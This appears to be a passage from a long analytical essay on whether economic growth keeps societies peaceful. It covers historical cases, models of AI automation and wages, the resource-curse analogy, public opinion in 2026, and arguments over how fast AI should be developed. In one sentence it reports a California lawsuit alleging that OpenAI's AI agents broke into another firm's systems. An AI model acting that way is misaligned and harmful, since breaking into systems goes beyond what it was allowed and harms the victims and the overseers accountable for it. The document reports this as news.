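Japan and West Germany still had plenty of conflict. In 1960, as oil replaced coal, Japan's Miike mine dismissed more than a thousand miners, and the strike and lockout that followed lasted most of the year. That summer huge crowds protested against a security treaty with the United States. The prime minister resigned, but his party chose a successor who promised to double national income in ten years, and the party won the next election. West Germany had its first post-war recession in 1966 and 1967. A far-right party entered several state parliaments, then won 4.3% of the national vote in 1969, short of the 5% it needed for seats. A deeper or longer slump might have led to a different outcome, but neither country had one during these years.

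The war could also explain nearly everything here. It had discredited the extreme right, and Soviet rule next door largely discredited communism in West Germany. America supplied aid, markets and military protection. Defeat may even explain the growth. The American Interest recounts Olson's later theory, from 1982, that war and occupation had destroyed the cartels and lobbies that hold mature economies back. If so, the growth and the calm both came partly from the defeat, and other countries can't expect growth to bring calm.

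### China: local protest under one-party rule

China has kept up fast growth for longer than any of the others. After 1978 the Communist Party let farm families sell what they grew beyond a quota, so the rural poor were among the first to gain. Later the cities pulled far ahead, and China went from fairly equal to unequal. Nearly everyone still became much better off, and about 800 million people escaped extreme poverty.

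The regime came closest to falling in 1989. Inflation had passed 18% the year before, and the government had slowed the economy to control it. Students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing to demand political reform, and many workers angry about prices and corruption joined them. The army cleared the streets in June and killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

The layoffs at China's state-owned companies were a much bigger economic blow but had less effect. Between 1998 and 2003, the companies laid off about 28 million workers who had expected to keep their jobs for life. Many blocked roads and railways, and villagers elsewhere fought officials over taxes and seized land. The police counted fewer than 10,000 group protests in 1993 and 74,000 in 2004. But the protesters mostly wanted something specific from a local official. The authorities often paid the protesters and jailed the organisers,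 and in 2006 the government abolished the main tax on farmers. Private companies were also hiring fast, though usually not the middle-aged workers the state companies had laid off.

The American Interest warned in 2006 that the gap between China's cities and countryside could make the government nervous and lead it to seek an outlet abroad for tension at home, as Germany's did before 1914. China has since become more assertive towards its neighbours. It's hard to say whether tension at home is the reason, because a richer country can also afford a larger navy.

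### Which explanation fits best

| Case | Did most people gain? | Check to growth | Legal outlets for protest | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Slowly and late | Poor harvest, 1830 | Parliament, press, petitions; few voters | Reform, no revolution |
| Russia | Somewhat | Slump in 1905; war from 1914 | Weak parliament, feeble unions | Revolutions in 1905 and 1917 |
| Iran | Unevenly | 1977 | Almost none | Revolution in 1979 |
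| South Korea | Yes | 1980, but not 1987 | Limited opposition party | Crackdown, then democracy |
| West Germany and Japan | Yes | Mild | Elections, unions, courts | Stable democracy |
| China | Yes, very unequally | 1989 | Almost none | Crackdown, one-party rule |

Of the possible explanations, speed of change fits these six cases worst. Japan and South Korea changed fastest and had no revolution, while Russia grew more slowly than any of the others except Britain and had more than one. Speed can still matter to particular people, as it did to the English threshers, but a country's growth rate is a poor guide to how many of its people are in that position.

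How the gains were divided is a better guide to the outcome, and the calmest case was the one where governments tried hardest to share them. But this doesn't explain why British workers waited so long for their share without a revolution, why South Koreans rebelled against a dictator who had made most of them richer, or why China's Communist Party stayed in power while inequality rose steeply.

Economic setbacks help explain when people protest. A bad harvest, a slump or a burst of inflation came shortly before the unrest in England in 1830, Russia in 1905, Iran in 1978 and China in 1989. But the setbacks can't have decided the outcome, because England widened the franchise, Russia gained a weak parliament, Iran's monarchy fell and China's government massacred protesters.

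Institutions fit the outcomes best, at least if we judge them by what was visible beforehand. The three tests are whether an opposition party could win power, whether workers could form a union, and whether parliament controlled the budget. West Germany and Japan pass all three. Britain in 1830 passes the first and third, and its unions had been legal, within narrow limits, since the 1820s. None of these three countries had a revolution. Russia, Iran, South Korea and China each fail at least two of the tests, and each had an uprising that threatened the regime.

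The tests don't predict what happens after that. Two of the four closed regimes fell to revolution, one negotiated its way to democracy and one is still in power. The immediate difference was whether rulers would order soldiers to shoot and whether the soldiers would obey, which nobody could reliably tell in advance. At the end of 1977 President Jimmy Carter toasted the shah's Iran as "an island of stability". Weak institutions can't explain Iran's collapse if the collapse is the only evidence that they were weak.

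Six cases can't settle the question, because there are nearly as many explanations as countries. The cases were also chosen from famous ones, which biases them in the same way as the lists of revolutions that Olson and Davies relied on. Including Taiwan would make growth look safer, because it grew fast under a dictatorship and became a democracy with much less violence than South Korea.

None of the six societies grew at close to 30% a year. In its fastest year since 1978, China grew about 15%. At 30%, an economy would match Japan's growth from 1950 to 1973 in about eight years, and Britain's from 1780 to 1850 in less than five. British politicians took nearly two years to pass the Reform Act, and in that time an economy growing at this rate would become about two-thirds larger.

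## Whether gains from AI would be shared, and how people react to automation

Friedman's argument applies only when most people gain. Factory owners in Britain and South Korea needed workers, so wages eventually rose as the economy grew. If machines could do nearly every job, output might grow rapidly while wages fell.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how this could happen. They divide all work into tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises as computers improve. The tasks are complements, so doing much more of one is of little use without more of the others.

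Automation affects wages in two ways. Plentiful machines take over tasks that used to occupy scarce workers, which raises output and makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But automation also crowds the same number of workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker's labor less valuable. The first effect is stronger early on, but the second eventually overtakes it.

The table applies their formula to an invented economy with ten machines per worker, where one machine does as much of an automated task as one person would. If a is the share of tasks that machines can do, output per worker is Y = 1 / (a²/10 + (1 − a)²) and the wage is (Y(1 − a))². Both formulas hold until a reaches 10/11, or about 91%.

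| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 70% of tasks. At 91%, the tasks that only humans can do are too few to employ everyone, so some people have to do work that machines can also do. From then on, workers earn only what it costs to use a machine for the same work.

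More investment can prevent this fall in wages. If there were forty machines per worker by the time machines could do 90% of tasks, the wage would be 10.9 instead of 1.2, because workers would be scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Whether wages fall in the long run depends on what fraction of the remaining human tasks machines take over each year. The next table uses the values they chose for their simulations.

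| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run growth of wages | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 15% | 6% | 18% |
| 20% | None, after a collapse | 18% |

Faster automation is better for workers up to a rate of 9% a year. Beyond that, wages grow more slowly than output, and above 18% they collapse. These thresholds are illustrative and assume that a unit of capital in a fully automated economy produces half its own value each year. If it produced only a third, roughly what capital produces today, wages would collapse at about 10%.

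All this assumes that some tasks will always be too complex for machines. If there is a limit to the complexity of human work, machines eventually do all of it, and wages collapse however much people invest. In a simulation where full automation takes twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large part of the economy but leaves many hard tasks. Wages also collapse, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

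Korinek and Suh also consider two complications with opposite effects on wages. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, investment runs into diminishing returns and wages eventually fall even when automation is slow. If AI automates research, productivity rises across the economy and wages can start growing again after a collapse. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so the model is a poor guide to wages in the distant future. It gives a clearer reason to worry about the transition, because wages can fall for years even if they later recover.

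A government could keep wages rising by holding back automation. In the twenty-year simulation, it would need to start in about year 14. This would reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy would produce only a small fraction of what it could have.

### A smaller share of a larger total

Workers' share of income can fall without their pay falling. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit. In this model, labour's share of income approaches zero, but workers as a group still earn more than they did before AI.

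The argument is that workers who moved to a zone without AI and produced things as they used to would earn their old wages there. In competitive markets, workers go where they produce the most, so those outside the zone must earn at least as much.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Restrepo compares against an economy with no computing power. Today's workers already earn more than they would in that economy, since they have machines to work with. In the ten-machine example, the wage likewise ends up no lower than before any automation, but it is 79% below its peak. Restrepo also concedes that the argument fails if people in the zone would need other scarce resources, since they would have to compete with the AI economy for them.

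How suddenly pay changes depends on whether computing power or software is limiting automation. If AI can do a job but there isn't yet enough computing power to do it everywhere, workers move to other tasks gradually. If computing power is plentiful and companies are waiting for the software, pay for a skill can drop as soon as the software works. Meanwhile, people whose jobs can't yet be automated would earn unusually high wages. Britain's handloom weavers experienced both the high wages and the drop in pay.

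Neither model includes much detail about who would own the machines. Korinek and Suh's has a single representative household that earns all the wages and owns all the capital, so it gets richer even when wages collapse. Real households own very different amounts of capital. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022.

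Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has all of it. American incomes before redistribution have a Gini of 0.42. They suggest it could reach 0.95 if full automation meant that all income came from capital and governments added no new redistribution. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

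### Jobs that people may want other people to do

People might go on paying for human work even when machines can do it just as well. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give the examples of priests, judges and lawmakers. If society kept enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages could keep rising.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects AI to make most goods cheap and spending to move to what he calls the relational sector, where the presence of a human is part of what people pay for. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, child care and hospitality, and says these sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He compares this shift to the one out of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on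 other things.

Experiments give this some support. Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people would pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that others couldn't have it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, people valued a print by a human artist 44% more if it was the only copy, but a print made with AI only 21% more. However, these experiments tested the desire to own something exclusive. Parents may want a human teacher for quite different reasons, and most nurses don't provide an exclusive service.

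The economist Philip Trammell takes the idea seriously but doubts it will keep labour's share high. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he shows that even a mild taste for human work could be enough in theory. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human services. Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can. But if L stays at 1 while K grows, each further machine-made good soon adds almost nothing. Human services then take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10.

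Trammell thinks real economies won't follow this pattern because inventors keep creating new things to buy. In a reply to Imas, he writes that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. Yet we spend almost none of our income on performers, though we are hundreds of times richer than people were then. Human services also take time, so a concert competes with whatever else people could do that evening. Governments and companies may also spend without limit on positional goods such as weapons or marketing.

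Imas concedes that labour's share of income may shrink, and claims only that it will remain substantial. That may be enough to keep people employed, but jobs in human services help less with relative deprivation. If most customers are owners of capital, many jobs would consist of serving much richer people, and a waiter with a secure job could still resent that.

### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

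A government that gets its income from a natural resource depends less on its people's work and taxes, so it has less reason to educate them or to bargain with them over how it spends the money. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put every government in this position. Taxes on employment provide just over 67% of government revenue in the United States and 46% in Britain, according to Dorrell. If AI replaced most workers, governments would have to tax AI companies instead, and those companies would need few employees.

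Political scientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether oil undermines democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that most earlier work compared oil states with other countries. When they compared each country with itself over time, they found no sign that dependence on oil and minerals has this effect.

*The Big Oil Change* reanalyzes the same data and concludes that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but that since about 1980 oil has made dictatorships much less likely to become democracies. In the 1970s, governments in developing countries took control of oil income that foreign companies had kept. This convincingly reconciles the findings, because oil money can't make a ruler less dependent on his people if someone else receives it.

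Even so, the effect is not universal. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, add that researchers have used "resource curse" to mean several different things, including democracies becoming less free and dictatorships lasting longer. The evidence is better for dictatorships lasting longer, so there is more reason to expect AI to strengthen existing dictatorships than to bring down old democracies.

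Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think Gulf rulers built welfare states because they feared revolts. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund.

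Drago and Laine expect the curse to be worse with AI. Oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to develop the rest of the economy. AI's owners would have less reason to do so, because AI keeps improving. AI might also replace officials, police and soldiers. A ruler with automated oil fields and armed drones would have less to fear from the kind of strikes and wavering soldiers that brought down the shah. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats a related outcome as a tail risk, unlikely but very harmful. In that outcome, AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

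The argument is weaker for countries where people can already vote out their government. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, because pensioners vote and because most people think they deserve support. Drago and Laine themselves cite evidence that countries which were already fairly democratic when they found oil avoided the damage. So voters could keep their share of the gains if they keep the power to vote governments out, but they could no longer withhold their labour, which would make it much harder to win back rights a government had taken away.

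### How the gains could reach everyone

Restrepo suggests two ways to share the income from AI. Governments could tax it and pay everyone a universal income, or they could treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and distribute the income from it. Norway's oil fund is a working example of public ownership, though it invests money from a resource the state already controlled.

The amount of money available is not the main obstacle to sharing the gains from AI. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, AI makes the economy 32% larger and owners of capital receive 55% of it, so their income equals 73% of what GDP would have been without AI. A 10% tax on that income would raise about 7% of no-AI GDP, if the tax didn't shrink the economy. Explosive growth would make sharing easier still. After ten years of 30% annual growth, 5% of output would equal about 70% of everything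 the economy produces today.

But taxes on capital can be costly. Dorrell cites a model of AI and inequality in Britain by economists at the International Monetary Fund. In it, a 15% tax on capital income left many households better off but reduced total income by more than twice the revenue it raised. Capital can also move abroad, which is why Trammell and Patel think only a global tax could stop inequality from becoming extreme. And if a few AI companies provided most of a government's tax revenue, the government might respond more to them than to voters.

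Some gains could spread without any tax. If AI gave everyone cheap and reliable medical or legal advice, a household whose pay hadn't risen would still live better. Adair Turner's point about cheap drugs implies that this improvement might hardly show up in GDP. However, the household would still have to pay rent, and prices of scarce things such as city land could rise as owners of capital grew richer. Free services are also unlikely to console people who have lost well-paid jobs, and political trouble has tended to start with such losses.

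### How robots and computers have changed votes

Industrial robots have taken over factory work since the 1990s, and this seems to have helped the radical right. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure to robots from the jobs that person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the country was installing robots. They didn't use current jobs because robots might already have pushed someone out of a factory and into a warehouse. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after allowing for traditional cultural views and hostility to immigrants.

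In the United States, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found in *Political Machinery* that Donald Trump did better in 2016 in places with more robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election. Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so a small shift in votes from almost any cause could have changed the result. The study also compares places, so it can't show that the people who lost work to robots were the ones who switched their votes.

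Computers in the workplace have had a calmer effect. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll (2022), in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and compared industries that invested heavily in information technology with others. Workers with a moderate or high level of education generally gained from this investment. As their industries became more digital, they became more likely to vote, and to support the Conservatives or whichever party was in government. Gallego and colleagues call these workers "ordinary winners" and consider them a stabilising force.

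This supports Friedman, since people whose own lives were improving were content with mainstream politics. But AI may benefit different people. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, pay falls in office and professional jobs, which employ many of the educated workers who gained from computers. If that happened, some of the most contented voters could become dissatisfied. The winners in other jobs, whose pay would rise by a third, might stabilise politics instead, though Olson would expect some of them to want more status as well.

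People harmed by automation don't necessarily blame it. Baobao Zhang (2022), in *No Rage Against the Machines*, ran three survey experiments in which American workers read about the effects of automation on jobs. Reading this convinced them that automation was a threat, but it did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Reading about a threat is much milder than losing a job, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence from elections. But it suggests that explaining the cause of job losses won't by itself turn anger at immigrants into support for retraining or welfare.

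AI may also make people lose faith in politics. In a survey of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries, those who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in politics (Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs, 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). Experiments in Britain and the United States had similar results, which makes it less likely that general pessimism explains the link. Together with Zhang's results, this suggests that people who fear AI might withdraw from politics before they demand redistribution.

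Workers who can organise have demanded protection from the technology. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. American dockworkers struck in 2024 for a complete ban on automating cranes, gates and lorries, but settled for a ban only on fully automated equipment. As Polanyi would have predicted, both groups tried to control how new technology was used in their work rather than wait for compensation. Unlike most office workers, they had unions and could stop valuable work.

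### Jobs, polls and protests in 2026

AI has not yet caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). That rate is low by historical standards, but if companies respond to AI by not replacing people who leave, young people would have trouble finding a first job well before the overall rate rose much.

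*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers usually lay off well over 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend.

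Subtracting one number from the other would not show that AI has created jobs, because they measure different things. The first adds up layoffs over three and a half years, and many of the people laid off will have found other work. The second counts the extra jobs that exist at one time, most of which will end when the buildings are finished. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or avoid mentioning it when it was the reason. Both figures could grow without the new jobs going to the people who lost theirs, since a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician in a distant county.

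Americans are already uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

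These polls can't show how people react to fast growth, because AI hasn't caused any yet. If the tunnel effect applied, people should be hopeful at this early stage, but most Americans don't seem to be. They may never have expected to share in the gains, or they may be worried about safety but would still welcome the money.

*Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. Several Asian countries have grown quickly within living memory, so their optimism fits Chinoy and colleagues' work on childhood growth. But Latin America has mostly grown slowly, so growth can't be the whole explanation.

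Much of the open conflict over AI has also been about danger. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems, alleging that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued five AI developers to stop them from building more advanced models, citing company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). People who believe those warnings would object to AI even if its profits were shared equally.

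Disputes over data centres are closer to distributional conflict, because a town may have to live with the noise and higher electricity bills while the profits go elsewhere. Data Center Watch (2025), a project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that local campaigns had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. The campaigns began before AI had much effect on growth or employment, and they gave people with no stake in AI companies a way to bargain with them.

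## What this implies for how fast AI should be developed

The 64% of Americans who tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast could mean that AI systems are improving too quickly, that the economy is changing too quickly, or that people are losing their jobs too quickly. Governments would need different policies to slow each of these.

| Speed | What could slow it | In the US in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
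| AI capability | Limits on training new models, or on the chips they need | Extremely fast |
| Growth of output | Rules on where companies may use AI; shortages of electricity | AI boom had added 0.3–0.6% to GDP |
| Job displacement | Taxes on automation; union contracts | Few layoffs, but hiring had stalled |

A ban on training new models would still let companies replace staff with existing ones. A tax on automation could protect jobs for a while without stopping any research. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Tomasik cites a warning by the researcher Carl Shulman that AI progress may be only loosely tied to economic growth. A slump that led to war, for instance, might speed up AI because governments would race to build it for their armies.

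### The argument for going faster

The case for speed based on social peace has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Economic growth makes societies less prone to conflict.
2. Faster AI development brings faster growth.
3. Slowing AI development therefore costs social peace.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the first premise than Sam Altman's 2013 claim that democracy fails without growth. Slumps and financial crises are dangerous for democracies, but there is little evidence that a country growing at 5% is calmer than one growing at 2%. Friedman's argument covers only growth that raises most people's living standards, and in a dictatorship growth tends to keep the ruler in power.

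The second premise is probably true in the long run, although AI had become far more capable by 2026 without adding much to growth. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because an economy without new AI models would still grow at something like 2% a year. In the worked example of Friedman's theory, that was more than enough for a minority to catch up without making anyone poorer.

Suppose AI would raise growth from 2% to 5%, and a pause delays this by two years. Output would be about 6% lower than without the pause, and the economy would stay a little over a year behind. That is a serious loss of income, and perhaps of medical progress, but the harm to social peace is less clear. By Brückner and Grüner's largest estimate, three extra points of growth would cut the far right's vote share by up to three percentage points. The pause would delay that benefit by two years, if an AI boom brought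 it at all.

An abrupt halt would be riskier than a gradual slowdown. Investors have bet heavily on AI, so a sudden ban could cause a financial crisis, and far-right parties might gain as they have after past crises. The social-peace argument is therefore a stronger case for making any slowdown gradual than for avoiding one.

Michael Strain, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2026 that the faster technology improves, the more social instability there will be and the harder laid-off workers will find it to get new jobs. He would still welcome productivity growth of 5% or 6% a year, about twice the rate at the peak of the 1990s computer boom. He thinks rich countries could absorb the disruption because they now have safety nets and widespread education.

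Strain admits that the answer depends on a society's goal, which might be the fastest possible growth or fast growth without a jump in poverty or long-term unemployment. He concedes that many people in the Rust Belt, the declining industrial region of the American Midwest and Northeast, would probably have preferred slower productivity growth in recent decades. He replies that few people would choose to go back to the 1970s. That is a good reason to value the wealth that growth eventually brings, but it doesn't show that the safety net would be adequate in a much faster transition.

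### The argument for going slower

Olson wanted slow, steady improvement because he thought rapid growth broke up societies. Economists have since tried to calculate how much slowing down would help workers displaced by a new technology.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models workers as living on islands, each representing a kind of job. A machine arrives that can do the work on some of the islands, and it gets cheaper every year. Workers on those islands can't earn more than the machine costs, so their pay falls along with its price, while pay on the other islands rises. Everyone gains in the long run, but workers take time to move. To match what happened to Americans in routine jobs after 1985, the paper assumes that 2.7% of the workers still on an affected island leave each year. At that rate, half are still there after 26 years.

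The best policy in this model is a temporary tax on the machines. Suppose a machine does a year's work for $50,000. A 10% tax raises its cost to $55,000, so the workers who compete with it can also earn $55,000, and the government has $5,000 per machine to share out. Some companies will put off buying machines, but a small tax mostly deters those that would have saved very little by automating. As workers move to jobs that don't compete with the machines, fewer people benefit from the tax, so the government should phase it out.

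Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the incomes of affected workers in routine jobs fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. Over a lifetime, this made them 1–3% worse off. A tax of 7.5–10% from 1985 to 1995, falling to 1% in 2020 at the earliest, would have left them up to 1% better off instead.

A tax can do much less when a shock hits a small group very hard. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that competition from Chinese imports made the affected 1.6% of American workers 9.5–12% worse off. The best tax on those imports would still have left them nearly 9% worse off.

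They find that slower technological progress would have brought no overall gain in either case, even without a tax, so their result is not an argument against rapid progress. If the machine cost $55,000 because engineers had made less progress, workers would earn the same $55,000 as under the tax. But companies would spend the extra $5,000 on a less efficient machine, and the government would have no tax revenue to share out. In this model, faster progress always makes society better off if the right tax is in place, but without that tax it can do harm, particularly if the technology arrives suddenly and workers are slow to move, both of which might be true of AI.

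*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi 2024) gives another reason to slow down. A displaced clerk might get through a few bad years by borrowing against her future pay, but banks are reluctant to lend to people without jobs. A company deciding whether to automate her work considers its own profits and ignores the harm of cutting her income when she can't borrow. Companies therefore automate too quickly, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality.

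In Beraja and Zorzi's model of the US economy, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to almost nothing by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated jobs gain the equivalent of consuming 0.80% more, other workers lose 0.19%, and people who start work later lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%, or $100 a year for someone who spends $50,000. In a 2022 draft, they estimated this gain at about 4%, so the estimate is very sensitive to how they build the model.

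These gains are small, but both models leave out riots, strikes and elections. If displaced workers riot or vote for extremists, slowing displacement has further benefits. Both models also use evidence from the automation of routine jobs, which took decades and left plenty of other work for people to move into. If AI could soon do most jobs, there would be little other work left, and slowing down would mainly give societies time to find another way of supporting people.

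### Paying people instead of delaying

One reply is that governments should let companies automate and compensate the workers who lose out. Lehr and Restrepo agree in principle, because a government that could send money to exactly the people whom machines had displaced would have no reason to tax the machines.

Supplementing wages would also be affordable. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that supplements worth about $20,000 for the average affected worker would help workers as much as the tax does. For ten million workers, that comes to $200 billion, less than 1% of one year's American GDP.

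It is difficult to get the money to the right people. The United States has had a programme for workers displaced by trade, but officials struggle to tell which workers lost their jobs to imports. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for every dollar of pay workers lost to Chinese competition, the programme paid out less than one extra cent. Broader programmes such as disability insurance paid out more, but they reach many people whom trade never affected. This record is a good reason to doubt Strain's confidence that today's safety nets could absorb growth of 5% or 6%.

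A tax on automation can also fund compensation for displaced workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that laid-off workers spend less, which hurts every company that sells to them. With ten equal companies, each bears only a tenth of the loss in sales that its own layoffs cause, so all of them lay off too many people. A tax equal to the other nine-tenths would correct this. The government could use the revenue to support displaced workers at first and to retrain them over a longer period.

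Whether workers would share in the gains from AI depends on who has political power. *Optimal Taxes and Basic Income During an Episode of Automation* assumes that workers are a majority and get the policy they vote for. In its model, they eventually tax capital more heavily than labour and pay themselves the revenue. The assumption is reasonable for a working democracy, but much less so for a country where AI has already made the government independent of its workers.

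Compensation might also protect living standards better than social peace. People who lose a respected job lose status as well as pay, and may resent depending on a cheque that a future government could cancel. A slower transition gives some of them time to retire or choose another career.

### Whether slower growth would buy time for safety

Many people who want AI to slow down worry more about existential risk (human extinction or an equally permanent disaster) than about jobs. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about this risk, asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether economic growth might be harmful. FAI stands for "friendly AI", which would reliably act in humanity's interest.

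He reasoned that making AI safe takes a long series of insights that each build on the last, so adding researchers doesn't speed it up much. People can build unsafe AI by combining many separate pieces, so that work goes faster with more researchers and computers, which a growing economy provides. Suppose safety research takes 25 years however many people work on it, while building powerful AI takes 1,000 team-years. With 40 teams, both take 25 years. If growth pays for 50 teams, powerful AI arrives after 20 years, five years before anyone knows how to make it safe.

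Yudkowsky asked whether a well-meaning person should pass up chances to speed up economic growth. He didn't recommend trying to slow the world economy, which he thought would have very little effect and could be risky. His argument depends on his guess that safety research is harder to divide among many people than other AI research. Overall economic growth also affects AI less now than one might have expected in 2013, since AI advanced extremely fast while the American economy grew about 2% a year. Slower growth today would delay AI much less than a direct limit on training new models.

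One reader commented on his post that a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but speed up military research. Another said that high growth with total peace would be much safer than the reverse, because a company may be satisfied with a limited AI tool, while a country at war would not be.

Tomasik accepts that trade and democracy make people more cooperative, but thinks this depends more on how rich the world is than on how fast it is growing. He thinks the important question is how wise and peaceful the world will be when powerful AI arrives. If powerful AI arrives once the economy is four times its present size, that will take about 70 years at 2% growth and 35 years at 4%. Faster growth would then help only if it made people become more cooperative at least twice as quickly. Nothing in the evidence on tolerance or zero-sum thinking suggests an effect that large.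 But Tomasik notes that the world might become less peaceful during the extra years that slower growth would take.

### Why faster progress might be safer

By contrast, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that the rate of technological growth that minimises existential risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

One argument for faster development is that the world is already dangerous. Suppose existing technology creates a 0.2% chance of catastrophe every year, and reaching a safer stage takes 50 years of progress. The total risk over that period is about 10%. If progress were twice as fast, the risk would be only about 5%, but if progress stopped for good, catastrophe would eventually be certain. Growth can also make the world safer because as people get richer, they gain less from buying more things and are willing to give up more for safety.

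The benefit of speed can be small. In an example from the paper's earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) calculate that skipping ten years ahead would raise the chance of long-term survival by only 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%.

The argument for faster development works best for dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as nuclear weapons, and less well for dangers that come from inventing something new. If each experiment carries its own risk, doing them all sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. If running several at once makes each more dangerous, going faster increases the risk. Many worries about AI are of this kind, because developers might train a system they can't control before they understand the previous one.

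The safest rate of technological progress could be positive and still be lower than today's. It can also be finite, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog that nonetheless treats the paper as a case against slowing down.

The basic result also assumes that all technology speeds up together, including the kinds that protect people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if safety measures improve at their own pace, speeding up everything else can make catastrophe certain in a world that might otherwise have survived. People who say that institutions need time to catch up with AI are worried about this.

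The argument about wealth and safety also depends on governments responding sensibly to risk. Commenting on an early draft in a discussion titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop richer societies from becoming safer. If so, the effect of growth on conflict could decide whether Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right. A boom would support their conclusion if it made rivals less afraid of each other, but undermine it if it suddenly made one country dominant.

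### How much risk growth could justify

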